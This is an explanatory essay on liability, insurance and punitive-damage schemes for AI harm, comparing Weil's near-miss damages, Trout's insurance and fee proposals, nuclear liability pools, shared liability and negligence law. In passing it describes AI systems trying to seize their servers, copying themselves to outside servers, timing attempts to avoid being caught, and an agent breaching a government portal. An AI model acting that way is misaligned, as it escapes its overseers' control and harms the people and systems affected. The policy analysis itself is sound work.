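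Weil argues that the scheme can work without many near misses, as long as each dangerous system is very likely to cause one before it causes a catastrophe. If the rule is already in place, the expectation of paying is enough to motivate developers, and careful ones may never have to pay. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil on AXRP, suggested that about ten cases would be much better than one because they would average out differences between juries, and Weil agreed that more cases would help.

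Filan also raised the harder problem that a highly capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it, with few accidents in between. Weil replied that a dangerous system could still reveal itself. It might aim only to finish its task and do nothing to avoid being caught afterwards, like the system in the clinical trial. It might try to take control of its server and fail because it lacked the ability or its developer was lucky. Even if one system would give no warning, a slightly different version might, so a developer that can't tell which it has built should still expect to pay.

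These replies are reasonable for systems whose faults are hard to predict, but they become less convincing as systems improve. A system that can judge when it is likely to get caught will make fewer failed attempts, so its developer will expect to pay less in near-miss damages. The incentive may therefore be weakest for the systems that pose the greatest risk. Weil acknowledges that nobody knows how the probabilities of small and large harms are related, and that some kinds of failure may have no near misses.

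Under Weil's formula, a near miss also has to cause an injury before anyone can collect. If a system tried to copy itself to an outside server and an engineer stopped it in time, there might be no plaintiff and no compensatory damages, so S would be zero. The fixed amount M in Hanson's schedule could cover such cases if the law let someone bring the claim.

### Estimating a catastrophe that did not happen

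Weil's formula requires a jury to estimate N, the expected harm from something that never happened. He suggests basing the estimate on safety tests of the AI system. For each route by which the system might cause a catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the chance that it has the necessary abilities, and another the chance that it would use them. Multiplying these two chances by the harm gives the expected harm from that route. The sum over the tested routes is a minimum for N because the testers will have missed some routes.

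Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes four objections to Weil's proposal. The proposal would use punitive damages in an unprecedented way, and may conflict with constitutional limits on them. Small harms correlated with uninsurable risks may be hard to find. Courts would estimate the correlation in an improvised and erratic way, without using all the available information. Finally, the damages would send developers such an indirect and noisy signal that they might consider good lawyers a safer investment than precautions.

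Weil answers worries about erratic juries mainly by arguing that their awards only have to be right on average. Developers respond to the damages they expect, so errors should cancel out. This holds for a risk-neutral developer that can pay every award. Suppose the correct award is $10bn, but juries choose $2bn half the time and $18bn the other half. A developer with $10bn would pay $2bn or $10bn, an average of only $6bn. The errors also have to be unrelated to how much care the developer took. If juries award the same average amount against developers that took great care and those that took none, the awards do not reward care, even if the average is right for the industry as a whole.

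Weil adds that every policy on AI risk depends on at least an implicit estimate of its size. A regulator deciding how strict to make its rules has to estimate the risk earlier and with less information than a jury, because the jury will know how the system failed. This is a good reply to people who prefer detailed regulation, though a regulator can sometimes see that a cheap precaution is worthwhile without putting a number on the risk.

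Jurors know that an accident happened, which can make a catastrophe look more likely than it did at deployment. Weil told AXRP that jurors should judge the risk as it should have appeared to the people who trained and deployed the system, without reading too much into the later failure. Suppose 100 of 10,000 similar systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Of these, 50 would cause a small accident and, independently, 20 would cause a $1tn catastrophe. About 50 of the other 9,900 systems would also cause a small accident. At deployment, the chance that a system would cause a catastrophe is 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%, so N is $2bn per system. Of the 100 systems that cause a small accident, ten would also cause a catastrophe, so the chance given the accident is 10%.

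| Punitive damages for each small accident | Amount | Total from 100 accidents | Share of the $20tn expected catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk as it appeared at deployment | $2bn | $200bn | 1% |
| Risk with hindsight | $100bn | $10tn | 50% |
| Risk at deployment, divided by the 1% chance of an accident | $200bn | $20tn | 100% |

If CT in Weil's formula means actual harm, a jury that ignored hindsight would charge far too little unless it also divided N by the chance of an accident. Relying on hindsight would bring the total much closer to the right amount, though the jury would judge each developer more harshly than the developer's information at the time justified. The usual legal objection to hindsight therefore makes the formula work worse under this reading. If CT means expected harm, the formula already includes the division, so the jury can safely ignore hindsight.

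### Charging before any accident

Rather than wait for a near miss, Trout proposes that the state charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on its estimated risk. In return, the state would cover losses that no private insurer would take on. The risk estimates would come from a regular survey of experts and developers. To encourage honesty, the state would pay respondents more for answers that proved more common than the group had predicted.

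A $2bn fee has the same expected cost as a 10% chance of a $20bn penalty, and many more firms could pay it. It would also cover catastrophes that give no warning. But the survey must estimate how risky each developer's system is before anything has gone wrong. In an interview on AXRP, Weil was asked about a similar idea, a tax on AI. He favours such taxes on carbon emissions, but he answered that a government can measure a ton of carbon dioxide and every ton does the same damage, while two AI systems of the same size may differ greatly in risk. A tax on size would charge careful and careless developers the same amount for systems of the same size.

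Trout's fee is meant to vary with each developer's risk, so this criticism applies only to the extent that the survey misses differences in risk. Experts who don't know about a developer's hidden precautions can't account for them. A near-miss penalty has an advantage here because a developer that secretly makes such accidents less likely will pay less often, whatever the experts believe.

### Who should receive the money

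The developer's incentive depends on how much it pays, but only a small part of that sum is needed to compensate the victims. In Weil's example, the victims receive all of it. A participant who lost $100,000 would collect $20.1m, and with awards that large, some people might be glad to take part in a dangerous trial. But large awards also encourage victims and their lawyers to find and prove cases, which matters when harm often goes undetected.

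Encarnacion (2022) argues in the *Texas Law Review* that punitive damages intended to deter especially bad conduct are windfalls for the plaintiff, though some other punitive damages are not. Courts need not give that money to the plaintiff. Split-recovery statutes, for example, send part of an award elsewhere. Hanson reached a similar view about his own schedule, proposing in a note added to Overcoming Bias in June 2024 that most of the money go to "a much more diffuse recipient" than the victims. (He would limit the victims to little more than D, the full damages, but presumably meant H, their harm.) The public is a natural choice, since the catastrophe would have fallen on it.

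Diverting the money gives developers a new way to escape the penalty. Suppose the clinical trial victims kept only their $10m in compensation and the state took the $2bn in punitive damages. The developer could offer the victims $15m to settle before trial. They would be $5m better off, the developer would save nearly $2bn, and the state would receive nothing. If the victims could also keep a tenth of the punitive damages, they would refuse anything below $210m, but the developer could still settle for a small fraction of what it ought to pay. To prevent this, the state would need the right to approve settlements or to bring its own claim for the catastrophic risk.

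Trout recommends spending the fees from his scheme on safety research, with the state adding more to projects that attract many private contributors. Near-miss damages could also fund such research. This might partly make up for the weak incentive to do research that reduces only the extreme risk, as long as a developer cannot use the fund to get its own penalty back.

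## Insurance and liability shared among firms

A government can have insurers charge firms for catastrophic risk by requiring firms to insure against their liability. The insurer collects a premium every year, whether or not anything goes wrong. Suppose a firm has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $5bn of harm but could pay only $1bn. Without insurance, it expects to pay $1m a year. A fair premium for full cover, equal to the average claims per year, would be $5m, which reflects the whole loss and which the firm can afford.

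### When compulsory insurance improves care

A premium makes a firm more careful only if care lowers the premium. The table shows the $50m example for a firm that must buy full cover at a fair price.

| Care | Cost of care | Premium if the insurer observes care | Firm's total cost | Premium if it does not | Firm's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $5m | $5m | $5m | $5m |
| Moderate | $1m | $2m | $3m | $5m | $6m |
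| High | $3m | $1.5m | $4.5m | $5m | $8m |

If the insurer can observe care, the firm's total cost equals the cost to society, and the firm chooses moderate care no matter how few assets it has. If the insurer can't observe care, the firm pays the same premium whatever it does and owes nothing after an accident. It therefore takes no care, and the insurer expects this and charges $5m. Shavell proved both results in his work on judgment-proof injurers.

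How much harm the second case does depends on how the firm would have behaved without insurance. A firm with only $15m takes no care anyway, and the mandate improves matters by stopping it from releasing products worth between $1.5m and $5m that do $5m of expected harm. But a firm with $30m would have taken moderate care without insurance. With full cover it takes none, and expected harm rises from $2m to $5m.

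Insurers usually respond by leaving part of the loss with the policyholder. If the firm with $30m has to pay the first $20m of any claim, moderate care saves it $1.2m on average, more than the $1m it costs. The same deductible is useless for the firm with $15m, which can't pay it. A deductible therefore only preserves an incentive that strict liability had already created, and adds nothing for a firm that was too poor to respond to liability.

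An insurer can improve hidden care in a poor firm only if it learns something that a court would not. Its inspections need not be very accurate. The inspector in the earlier example clears 80% of firms that took moderate care and 10% of those that took none. A court could use that inspector only after an accident, but an insurer can send one every year and give a $1.5m discount to firms that pass. Moderate care then raises the expected discount by $1.05m, which is enough to pay for it. But the firm gains nothing from precautions that no inspector could detect.

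An insurer can also raise premiums after an accident, which puts the firm's future earnings at stake as well as its present assets. A firm that would lose $12m at once and another $6m in later premiums has $18m to lose, so it takes moderate care. This works less well for disasters, because the owners may close the firm instead of paying, and because most firms will never have an accident that an insurer could learn from.

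A government could instead require every firm to hold a minimum amount of assets. If the minimum were $20m, firms in the example would take moderate care without anyone monitoring them. But the rule would exclude a small firm with a valuable product. Trout reports that the theory tends to favour asset requirements when firms mainly control the probability of an accident, and insurance when they mainly control its size.

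### Texas oil producers

The best evidence on such mandates comes from oil wells. When a producer goes bankrupt without plugging its wells, they can leak into groundwater, and the state has to pay for the clean-up. Texas used to let most producers pay a small annual fee instead of providing security for these costs. In the early 2000s it began requiring all producers to post a bond, generally from $25,000 for those with up to ten wells to $250,000 for those with 100 or more.

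In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower studied the change. Producers had to comply when they renewed their annual licences, so he could look for changes in each firm's behaviour around its renewal date. The working-paper version reports that about 6% of producers left the market immediately. They were mostly small and tended to have worse environmental records than the producers that stayed. Among the firms that remained, the smallest 80% cut oil production by about 4% on average, while the largest 20% did not change theirs. Environmental outcomes, including those related to groundwater, improved sharply.

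This is good evidence that small firms had been relying on bankruptcy to avoid costs, but weaker evidence for insurance itself. A company that issues a bond can demand its money back from the producer after paying a claim, so the producer still has its own assets at stake. Ordinary insurance removes that exposure. An unplugged well is also easy to find and costs little compared with an AI catastrophe.

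### Why some losses are uninsurable

Some losses are too large for the insurance industry to cover. Trout finds that the largest property and liability policies are in the low billions of dollars, and that a company can get at most about $20bn of cover by combining several of them. American property and casualty insurers hold a total surplus of about $1.1tn to pay for every kind of disaster.

Correlation can make even small losses uninsurable. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $10m in a year. It expects to pay $1bn in claims. If the losses are independent, about $1.3bn will cover the claims in 199 years out of 200, the standard European regulators set. Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, and the only risk is a 1% chance that the model fails everywhere at once. The expected claims are still $1bn, but the insurer needs $100bn to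 meet the same standard. If investors want an 8% return on the capital they put at risk, premiums must be about eight times the expected claims. This concern is realistic because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

When the probability of an accident is unknown, an insurer and a developer may struggle to agree on a price. Suppose the insurer thinks the chance of a $1bn loss is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%. Its fair premium is $5.5m, but a risk-neutral developer that is sure the chance is 0.1% will pay no more than $1m. Insurers also tend to add a charge for uncertainty, which Trout thinks is a learned defence against their own winner's curse. Even if a mandate forces the developer to buy at the insurer's price, insurers can still refuse to sell.

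### Cover for AI companies in 2026

Most insurance for harm caused by AI is still unintentional. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026 by a group of insurers, academics and AI researchers, finds that the great majority of the risk from AI agents falls under ordinary cyber, professional and general liability policies that don't mention AI. Insurers have not charged for this risk. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

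Insurers that notice this exposure have started to exclude it. In 2025 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover. Existing policies already excluded most catastrophes. Trout considers it almost certain that they exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. The policies also cap the payout for any single error, however many people sue.

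New policies written for AI cover some of the gap. Start-ups such as Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company sell them, as do established insurers such as Munich Re and Chubb. When Trout reviewed these policies in 2025, they covered only small and medium-sized accidents that harmed customers. Coverage limits for developers also looked small. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300m for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower.

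*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that businesses could have cover in the billions by 2030 if insurers pool incident data and agree on standards. It also advises insurers to exclude losses they can't yet insure because many policyholders would suffer them at once, such as losses from a failure at an AI model supplier. It predicts that the largest risks, such as an AI system escaping human control, will require new institutions.

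### When insurers reduce harm

People have argued for decades about whether insurers make their customers safer. Trout's 2025 framework addresses this question in two steps. The first is to identify why firms would take too little care without insurance, since insurers can help only if such a problem exists. The second is to determine whether insurers would do more to correct that problem than their cover would do to weaken firms' incentive to take care.

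In this framework, the room for improvement is greatest for rare, severe accidents that harm outsiders. Customers who can judge a product's safety will pay more for a safer one, so the market already rewards some of the care that protects them, but it doesn't reward developers for protecting outsiders. Managers and founders may also neglect disasters that are unlikely to happen while they are in charge. Insurance counters this by charging the firm part of the cost in this year's premium.

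Safety research is another possible gain. Suppose a $10m project would save each of five developers $4m in expected liability. None of them would pay for it alone, but an insurer covering all five would save $20m in claims. (If competition later forced the insurer to pass the savings on, it would have less reason to fund the next project.)

Financial distress complicates the case for insurance. Trout discusses a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which owners also value the future profits they would lose if the firm failed. Owners may take more care than is efficient if the main threat to the firm is a large liability, but they cut spending on safety to survive if the main threat is low profits. Evans and Gilpatric doubt that insurance helps much when low profits are the main threat, and prefer to require firms to hold a minimum level of assets. Trout replies that this requirement would push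 more firms to the edge of failure, and that insurers can set safety conditions or refuse cover as well as adjust prices.

The evidence on whether insurers reduce harm is mixed. In one American study that Trout cites, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. But he also cites research showing that the insurers of company directors often do little to prevent misconduct, and that cyber insurers have hired lawyers who keep damaging findings secret. An insurer benefits from fewer successful claims, which it can achieve without reducing harm. Trout favours strict liability because it makes legal manoeuvres less useful compared with real precautions.

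He expects insurers to work harder when a single claim could be enormous, because waiting for data would be too risky. For advanced AI, he recommends an insurance mandate that covers only catastrophes and encourages one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, which its policyholders own. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns.

The framework identifies possible benefits but does not estimate their size. Trout concedes that insurance would do little to help the largest developers pay for a catastrophe, because $20bn of cover is small compared with their own resources. In 2025 he thought a sudden $20bn liability might bankrupt OpenAI, which investors then valued at $300bn. By September 2026, Reuters reported that the company was seeking new funding at a valuation of about $1.4tn. For a developer of that size, the case for compulsory insurance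 depends on whether insurers would notice hidden carelessness and act on it.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is the main model for insuring a technology that could cause a catastrophe. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American reactor operators to carry insurance and caps what the industry owes for an accident. After a serious release of radiation, operators give up most of their legal defences, so their liability is in effect strict. In many other countries only the operator is liable, whereas American victims can still sue a supplier, although the operators' insurance pays for the supplier.

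Trout proposes a similar regime for AI, in which developers would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Making only the developer liable lets insurers commit more money to each developer, because they know the same accident won't also produce claims under the policies of its suppliers and customers.

Since January 2024, operators in the United States have had to carry $500m of private insurance for each large nuclear site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors share the excess. Under the 2023 inflation adjustment, they owe up to about $166m for each reactor, including a surcharge for legal costs, but pay no more than about $25m per reactor in a year. With around 95 reactors, the two layers come to about $16bn. Congress would have to decide how to pay for anything above that total. It renewed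 the scheme in 2024 for another 40 years.

The shared layer creates an unusual incentive. An owner with one reactor pays the same $166m whether the accident happens at its own plant or at someone else's. Suppose it can reduce the annual chance of a $16bn accident at its plant by 0.1 percentage points. This saves the owner $166,000 a year in expected payments to the pool and saves the owners of the other 94 reactors about $15.6m. The direct incentive for care is tiny, but everyone else has a strong reason to watch. (An owner also has other reasons to be careful, since an accident could destroy a valuable plant.)

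American nuclear operators monitor one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It inspects plants, grades them and shares good practice, and the industry's mutual insurer uses the results to set premiums. The institute once took unheeded warnings about a plant to the owner's board and the federal regulator, and two senior executives lost their jobs as a result. But shared liability alone did not produce this system. Congress added the shared layer of liability in 1975, and as Trout points out, operators set up effective self-regulation only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A private insurer already covered liability claims before the accident, and that insurance did not prevent it either.

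People disagree about whether the cap makes reactors less safe. Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits liability, so compulsory insurance with a cap well above what a firm could pay is better than no cap. This is a sound argument for a high cap, but it doesn't fit the American one very well, because several companies that own reactors are worth tens of billions of dollars. Without the Act, they might have far more than $166m per reactor to lose.

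The best way to settle the matter would be to estimate the expected harm above the cap, which equals the value of the incentive that the cap removes. In 1990 Dubin and Rothwell put the benefit of the cap to the industry at about $22m a year for each reactor. Heyes and Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3m. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000 in 2008. Removing the cap would make a precaution that halved the risk of a very large accident worth $300,000 a year more to an operator if the lowest estimate is right, and $11m more if the highest is.

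These estimates depend on the probability of accidents that have hardly ever happened and on the size of the worst ones. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster, including clean-up and decommissioning, at ¥21.5tn (then about $190bn), roughly twelve times the American pool.

### A government insurer of last resort

Governments often end up paying for losses that no insurer will cover. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew cover for terrorism, which halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. The American government then agreed to share future losses, and insurers returned. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that an AI catastrophe could follow the same course. It estimates that an event with about $100bn of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew.

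A government guarantee also weakens the incentive for care unless the government charges for the risk. Past schemes have priced the risk badly. Trout notes that when the American government indemnified nuclear operators, it charged a fixed amount per unit of a plant's maximum power. An operator could lower the fee only by designing a smaller plant. The terrorism scheme charges roughly flat rates, and only after a loss.

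Trout's proposed AI Disaster Insurance Program would charge developers a fee for each large training run. Developers know the most about the risks, but they have a reason to understate them because they want low fees. Trout therefore suggests that the government survey developers about the risks and ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee. Developers could then lower their fees only by agreeing to underrate one another's risks. Each would do better to break that agreement, because rating its rivals' risks higher would raise their costs. The government would also fine collusion and reward whistleblowers.

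This removes one bias but may introduce another, because developers would have a reason to exaggerate the dangers of their rivals' systems. Trout relies on independent experts outnumbering the developers and on payments that reward honest answers if respondents expect most others to be honest.

The plan for spending the fees has a similar weakness. Under the matching formula Trout recommends, a research project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If one developer gives $4m, the government adds nothing, but if four developers give $1m each, it adds $12m, for a total of $16m. A single developer would therefore gain by disguising its $4m as gifts from four developers, and Trout accepts that the scheme needs defences against this.

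### Charging every firm for the group's excess harm

Insurance and government fees both require someone to assess individual firms. In 2007 the legal scholars Robert Cooter and Ariel Porat proposed a rule, called total liability for excessive harm, for cases in which a court can measure the total harm done by a group but can't tell how much each member caused. The court estimates how much harm the group would do if every member took efficient care. If the actual total is higher, each member pays the entire excess.

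Suppose six developers' systems cause a steady stream of small losses that can't be traced to any one developer. Each developer causes $5m of harm a year if it takes no care, $2m if it spends $1m on moderate care, and $1.5m if it spends $3m on high care. Moderate care is efficient, so the court sets the threshold at $12m.

If all six developers take moderate care, they owe nothing. If one stops taking care, it saves $1m but raises total harm to $15m, and each of the six has to pay $3m. Taking high care would cost a developer another $2m and save it nothing. Each developer therefore chooses moderate care whatever the others do, as long as total harm is not already below the threshold. If the six shared the total harm equally instead, a developer that stopped taking care would save $1m and pay only $0.5m more, so all of them would stop.

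The rule makes each firm pay a full dollar for each extra dollar of harm, without anyone having to observe the firm's care. The court needs only the total harm and a good estimate of the threshold. But the developers pay little only because the harm is predictable.

Now suppose the same average harm comes from rare accidents that each cost $50m. One accident puts the total $38m over the threshold, so the six developers pay $38m each, or $228m altogether. They still choose moderate care. But each expects to pay about $9.4m a year while causing only $2m of expected harm, so it would withhold many useful products. The court could correct this by charging each developer the total harm minus the $10m expected from the other five. But in a year without accidents, the government would have to pay the developers $60m altogether.

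Collusion causes two problems in this version. Since one accident costs the group at least $228m, the developers would gain by all agreeing to take high care, even though each would spend an extra $2m to remove only $0.5m of expected harm. They would gain much more by hiding accidents. A developer that discovers a rival's accident would normally be glad to report it, but under this rule reporting would cost it $38m.

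The rule is also vulnerable to insolvency. A developer with only $15m to lose would save at most $0.9m by taking moderate care, which costs $1m, so it would take none. Each of the other five would then expect to pay at least $2.3m more a year. They would cover the $1m themselves if they could check that the poor developer had taken care. If they couldn't check, they could pay it a bonus for avoiding accidents, but only if they could tell which developer had caused each accident. The rule is designed for situations in which a court can't tell, and the other developers may not be able to either.

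### Sharing the part that one firm cannot pay

Benjamin Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) proposes a less extreme approach, in which the responsible firm stays liable and its competitors pay only what it can't. This resembles the nuclear industry's second layer, except that the firm that caused the accident would exhaust its own resources first.

Suppose five developers can each pay $10bn, and one of them has a 1% chance of causing a $50bn catastrophe. A precaution that halves this risk is worth $250m to society. Under ordinary liability, it is worth $50m to that developer and nothing to its competitors. Under shared residual liability, it is also worth $50m to each of the other four, so together they have a reason to pay for the precaution or insist on it.

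AI developers may be better placed than a court or an insurer to monitor one another's precautions, because they build similar systems, know which shortcuts are tempting, and often hire one another's staff. But a careless developer won't readily open its files to rivals, and rivals might use safety as an excuse to obstruct it or learn its secrets. American nuclear operators found co-operation easier partly because most of them served separate regions. A safety agreement among AI developers could also break competition law. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, could be a starting point but is still far from filling this role.

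Each competitor would also prefer to let the others do the monitoring. If a proper inspection cost $60m, no single competitor would pay for it to protect its own $50m, even though the four together have $200m at stake. A joint inspectorate or a mutual insurer would solve this problem, so Trout thinks collective liability may need to come with a mandate.

The scheme's greatest weakness is that the competitors may be unable to pay after an accident. A catastrophe caused by one AI system could drive customers and investors away from the whole industry. If it halved what each of the other four firms could pay, they would together contribute $20bn instead of $40bn. Because each firm would expect to pay less, it would have less reason to monitor beforehand.

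### Making lenders pay

A court could also hold whoever financed the firm liable. Che and Spier's taxi example showed that this can backfire by raising the interest rate, and the $50m example shows when it does. Suppose a firm has $15m to lose and its lender must pay the other $35m after an accident.

If the lender can observe care, it charges the firm an average of $3.5m for this risk when the firm takes no care and $1.4m when it takes moderate care. Moderate care therefore saves the firm $2.1m in interest and $0.9m in its own expected losses, so it is worth the full $3m to the firm. If the lender can't observe care, it assumes the firm takes none and adds about $3.9m to the interest. The firm pays this extra amount only if there is no accident, so an accident costs it $11.1m instead of $15m. Moderate care is worth only $0.67m to the firm in this case, compared with $0.9m if the lender had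 not been liable.

Lender liability therefore has the same weakness as insurance when care is hidden. The law can also discourage lenders from checking borrowers' precautions. In 1990 an American appeals court suggested that a lender might have to pay to clean up toxic waste if it was involved enough in a borrower's finances to influence how the borrower handled the waste. Congress narrowed the rule in 1996 to lenders that take part in management, but lenders still have a reason to avoid getting involved in borrowers' safety.

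The rule would not apply to much of AI developers' funding, because many of them raise money by selling shares. Shareholders can lose their investment but normally owe nothing more.

### Liability along the AI supply chain

Many companies that use AI buy access to a model from another company, so legislators have to decide which of them should be liable when the model causes harm. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one provider that sells access to several competing firms. The analysis covers everyday failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, but not catastrophes.

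Each firm's cost of producing one unit is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here k is the firm's own spending on safety, measured by the amount of training data it collects, and n is the provider's. The exponent ρ, between zero and one, measures how well the provider's data suit the firm's needs, and β measures how quickly more data reduce accidents. Safety spending can lower the part of the cost given by the constant b, but not the part given by a. The provider chooses n and then bargains with each firm over the access fee.

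In this market the provider may spend too little on safety. Suppose some extra training would raise the profits of ten firms by $1m each. If the provider has half the bargaining power and charges by subscription, it can capture only $5m of the $10m benefit, so it won't spend more than that. The firms themselves tend to spend more than would maximise the industry's profits, because each hopes to gain customers from the others.

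Tsoy finds that dividing the existing liability between the provider and the firms changes only the fee, so it does not correct the provider's incentive. If a firm expects to pay $3m in damages and half of this moves to the provider, the fee rises by $1.5m. Both sides earn the same profits and spend the same amounts on safety as before.

New liability, added to what the firms already owe, does have an effect. Spending on safety depends on the product

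(1 − a − w) × b,

where 1 is the highest price any customer would pay and w is the provider's cost of running the model for each unit. If the provider also becomes liable for a_p + b_p/(k + n^ρ)^β per unit, this changes to

(1 − a − a_p − w) × (b + b_p).

The second factor rises because safety now saves more money. The first falls because the product is less profitable, so the firms sell less of it. Suppose the first factor is originally 0.5, the second is 0.02, and β is 1. If a_p and b_p are both 0.01, the amount of safety data a firm wants its model to have rises by about 21%. If a_p is 0.2 and b_p is only 0.005, that amount falls by about 13%. Liability for harm that nobody can prevent may therefore reduce safety spending.

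The result about dividing liability depends on two assumptions that often fail when care is hidden. The first is that the provider can verify the firm's safety spending, because when Tsoy makes the provider liable, the two sides bargain over that spending as well as the fee. If the provider can't verify it, a firm that has passed its liability to the provider has less reason to be careful. The second assumption is that both sides can pay what they owe. Pommey studied penalties shared between a developer and its contractor and showed that the division matters once one of them can't pay. When a small company builds an agent on a large provider's model, the provider may be unable to verify the company's safety spending, and the company may be unable to pay what it owes. Moving the company's liability to the provider could therefore make more money available to victims while making the company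 less careful.

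## What current law penalises, and where direct safety rules do better

People harmed by an AI system in the United States will usually have to sue for negligence. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) finds that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Strict liability for defective products might also apply, but no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

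Negligence damages rise with the harm, as the theory recommends, but only for some kinds of harm. A careless developer owes damages for physical injury and property damage, but has a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss or emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. He also imagines a system that repeatedly enters a company's database, damages nothing, and leaves the company with a large bill for investigating. Existing tort law offers no remedy in either case, however large the loss.

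Treating AI models as products would close only part of this gap, because product liability covers things that a company sells or distributes. It would not cover a stolen model or one that the developer was using internally. If the agent that breached Australia's Medicare portal was still in training or testing, as OpenAI's review of its past runs suggests, product liability would not apply to the breach.

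Early lawsuits show that courts can examine some precautions that outsiders can't see. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family of a teenager who killed himself after talking to a chatbot alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly. A court can order a company to hand over documents relevant to such a dispute, but it can't recover information that nobody recorded.

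### Strict liability or a stronger negligence rule

Weil would make AI developers strictly liable, partly because courts could then avoid deciding what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. Ramakrishnan wants courts to develop negligence law instead. One of his main objections to strict liability is that AI benefits many people who pay the developer little or nothing.

Suppose a developer could let users search software for security faults. The service would be worth $30m to society, of which the developer would earn $5m, but it would also help criminals do an expected $10m of harm. Society would gain $20m, yet a strictly liable developer would lose $5m and so withhold the service. Weil proposes rewarding the wider benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy would not help, because the developer could collect it and still withhold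 the service. The government would have to subsidise this particular capability. A court applying a negligence rule could take the $30m into account without a subsidy, but it would need a reasonable estimate of it.

Ramakrishnan also takes Shavell's finding that negligence works better when an injurer cannot pay in full and applies it to AI. In his example, a developer with $5bn could cause a $200bn catastrophe and can choose among three safety regimes. The table adds the cost of each regime to society and to the developer, assuming a negligence court observes the developer's choice perfectly.

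| Safety regime | Cost | Risk | Total social cost | Developer's cost, strict liability | Developer's cost, court requires advanced regime | Developer's cost, court requires comprehensive regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4bn | $100m | $100m | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2.01bn | $60m | $60m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1.05bn | $75m | $50m | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $0.4bn | $205m | $200m | $200m |

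Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime. Under negligence, a court can get the developer to adopt the advanced regime by requiring it, which supports Ramakrishnan's argument. But if the court requires the comprehensive regime, which is the efficient one, the developer still chooses the basic regime. Meeting that standard would cost the developer $200m, while breaking it costs $60m on average, because the developer can never lose more than its $5bn. Negligence therefore only partly corrects the weak incentives that insolvency creates, even when the court can observe every precaution.

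Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine for cases where it is hard to prove whether the developer was careful. If a model encourages a user to commit suicide, or does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, the jury could infer negligence without further evidence. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. A developer that could not prove this would pay damages after every such malfunction, as it would under strict liability.

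The stronger version also rewards good records. Suppose the firm in the $50m example has an 80% chance of convincing a court that it was careful if it took moderate care, and a 10% chance if it took none. Moderate care then lowers its expected damages from $4.5m to $0.4m, so the firm spends the $1m. But it expects to pay for only a fifth of the $2m of expected harm that remains, so it may still release products that do more harm than good.

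The two scholars also disagree about whether a court can fault a developer for releasing a model at all. Ramakrishnan reports that Weil's latest work, a July 2026 manuscript, says negligence does not apply when a system fails in a way that no known precaution could have prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a system can itself be negligent. Courts have accepted similar claims against drug companies that sold medicines too harmful for anyone to use. In the AI cases he examined, no developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

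This reply weakens the usual view that courts ignore how much of an activity a firm undertakes when they judge negligence. But to decide whether a release was reasonable, a court has to know how much risk remained after the developer's precautions, and it will often have to guess if those precautions are hidden.

Negligence also requires proof that the developer's lack of care caused the injury. Weil expects this to defeat many claims, because nobody can show how an opaque model would have behaved if the developer had tested it more. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often require less proof of causation when the evidence of negligence is strong, as they did in asbestos cases.

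Some ways of releasing a model make it hard to prove even that the model was involved. A company that runs its model on its own servers can log a criminal's requests, but it usually can't once it has published the model for anyone to download. Strict liability therefore gives developers a reason to choose the less traceable release. Negligence liability does too, but Ramakrishnan notes that a developer who chose that release without good reason would be more likely to be found negligent.

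### Whether jurors apply the rules as written

A liability schedule works as intended only if jurors report what they believe happened, instead of adjusting their findings to get the payment they prefer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 199 American adults who acted as mock jurors. Each read two of four stories about accidental harm involving generative AI, such as one in which a system deleted a business's data. The jurors divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the company that deployed the system, its user and the system itself. They divided it again after learning that an AI system cannot legally bear fault. Finally, they learnt how the law turns fault into payments and divided the fault a third time, using a calculator that showed what each party would pay or receive.

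Some jurors learnt of a rule under which liability jumps at a certain share of fault. Under one such rule, a victim who bears half the fault receives nothing. Under another, a deployer that bears at least 51% can owe the user's share as well as its own. Jurors changed their findings enough to cross a threshold in only 10 of 258 answers (3.9%) when they knew about a jump, and in 3 of 131 (2.3%) when they did not. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself, but together they shifted findings in the victim's favour by an estimated 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

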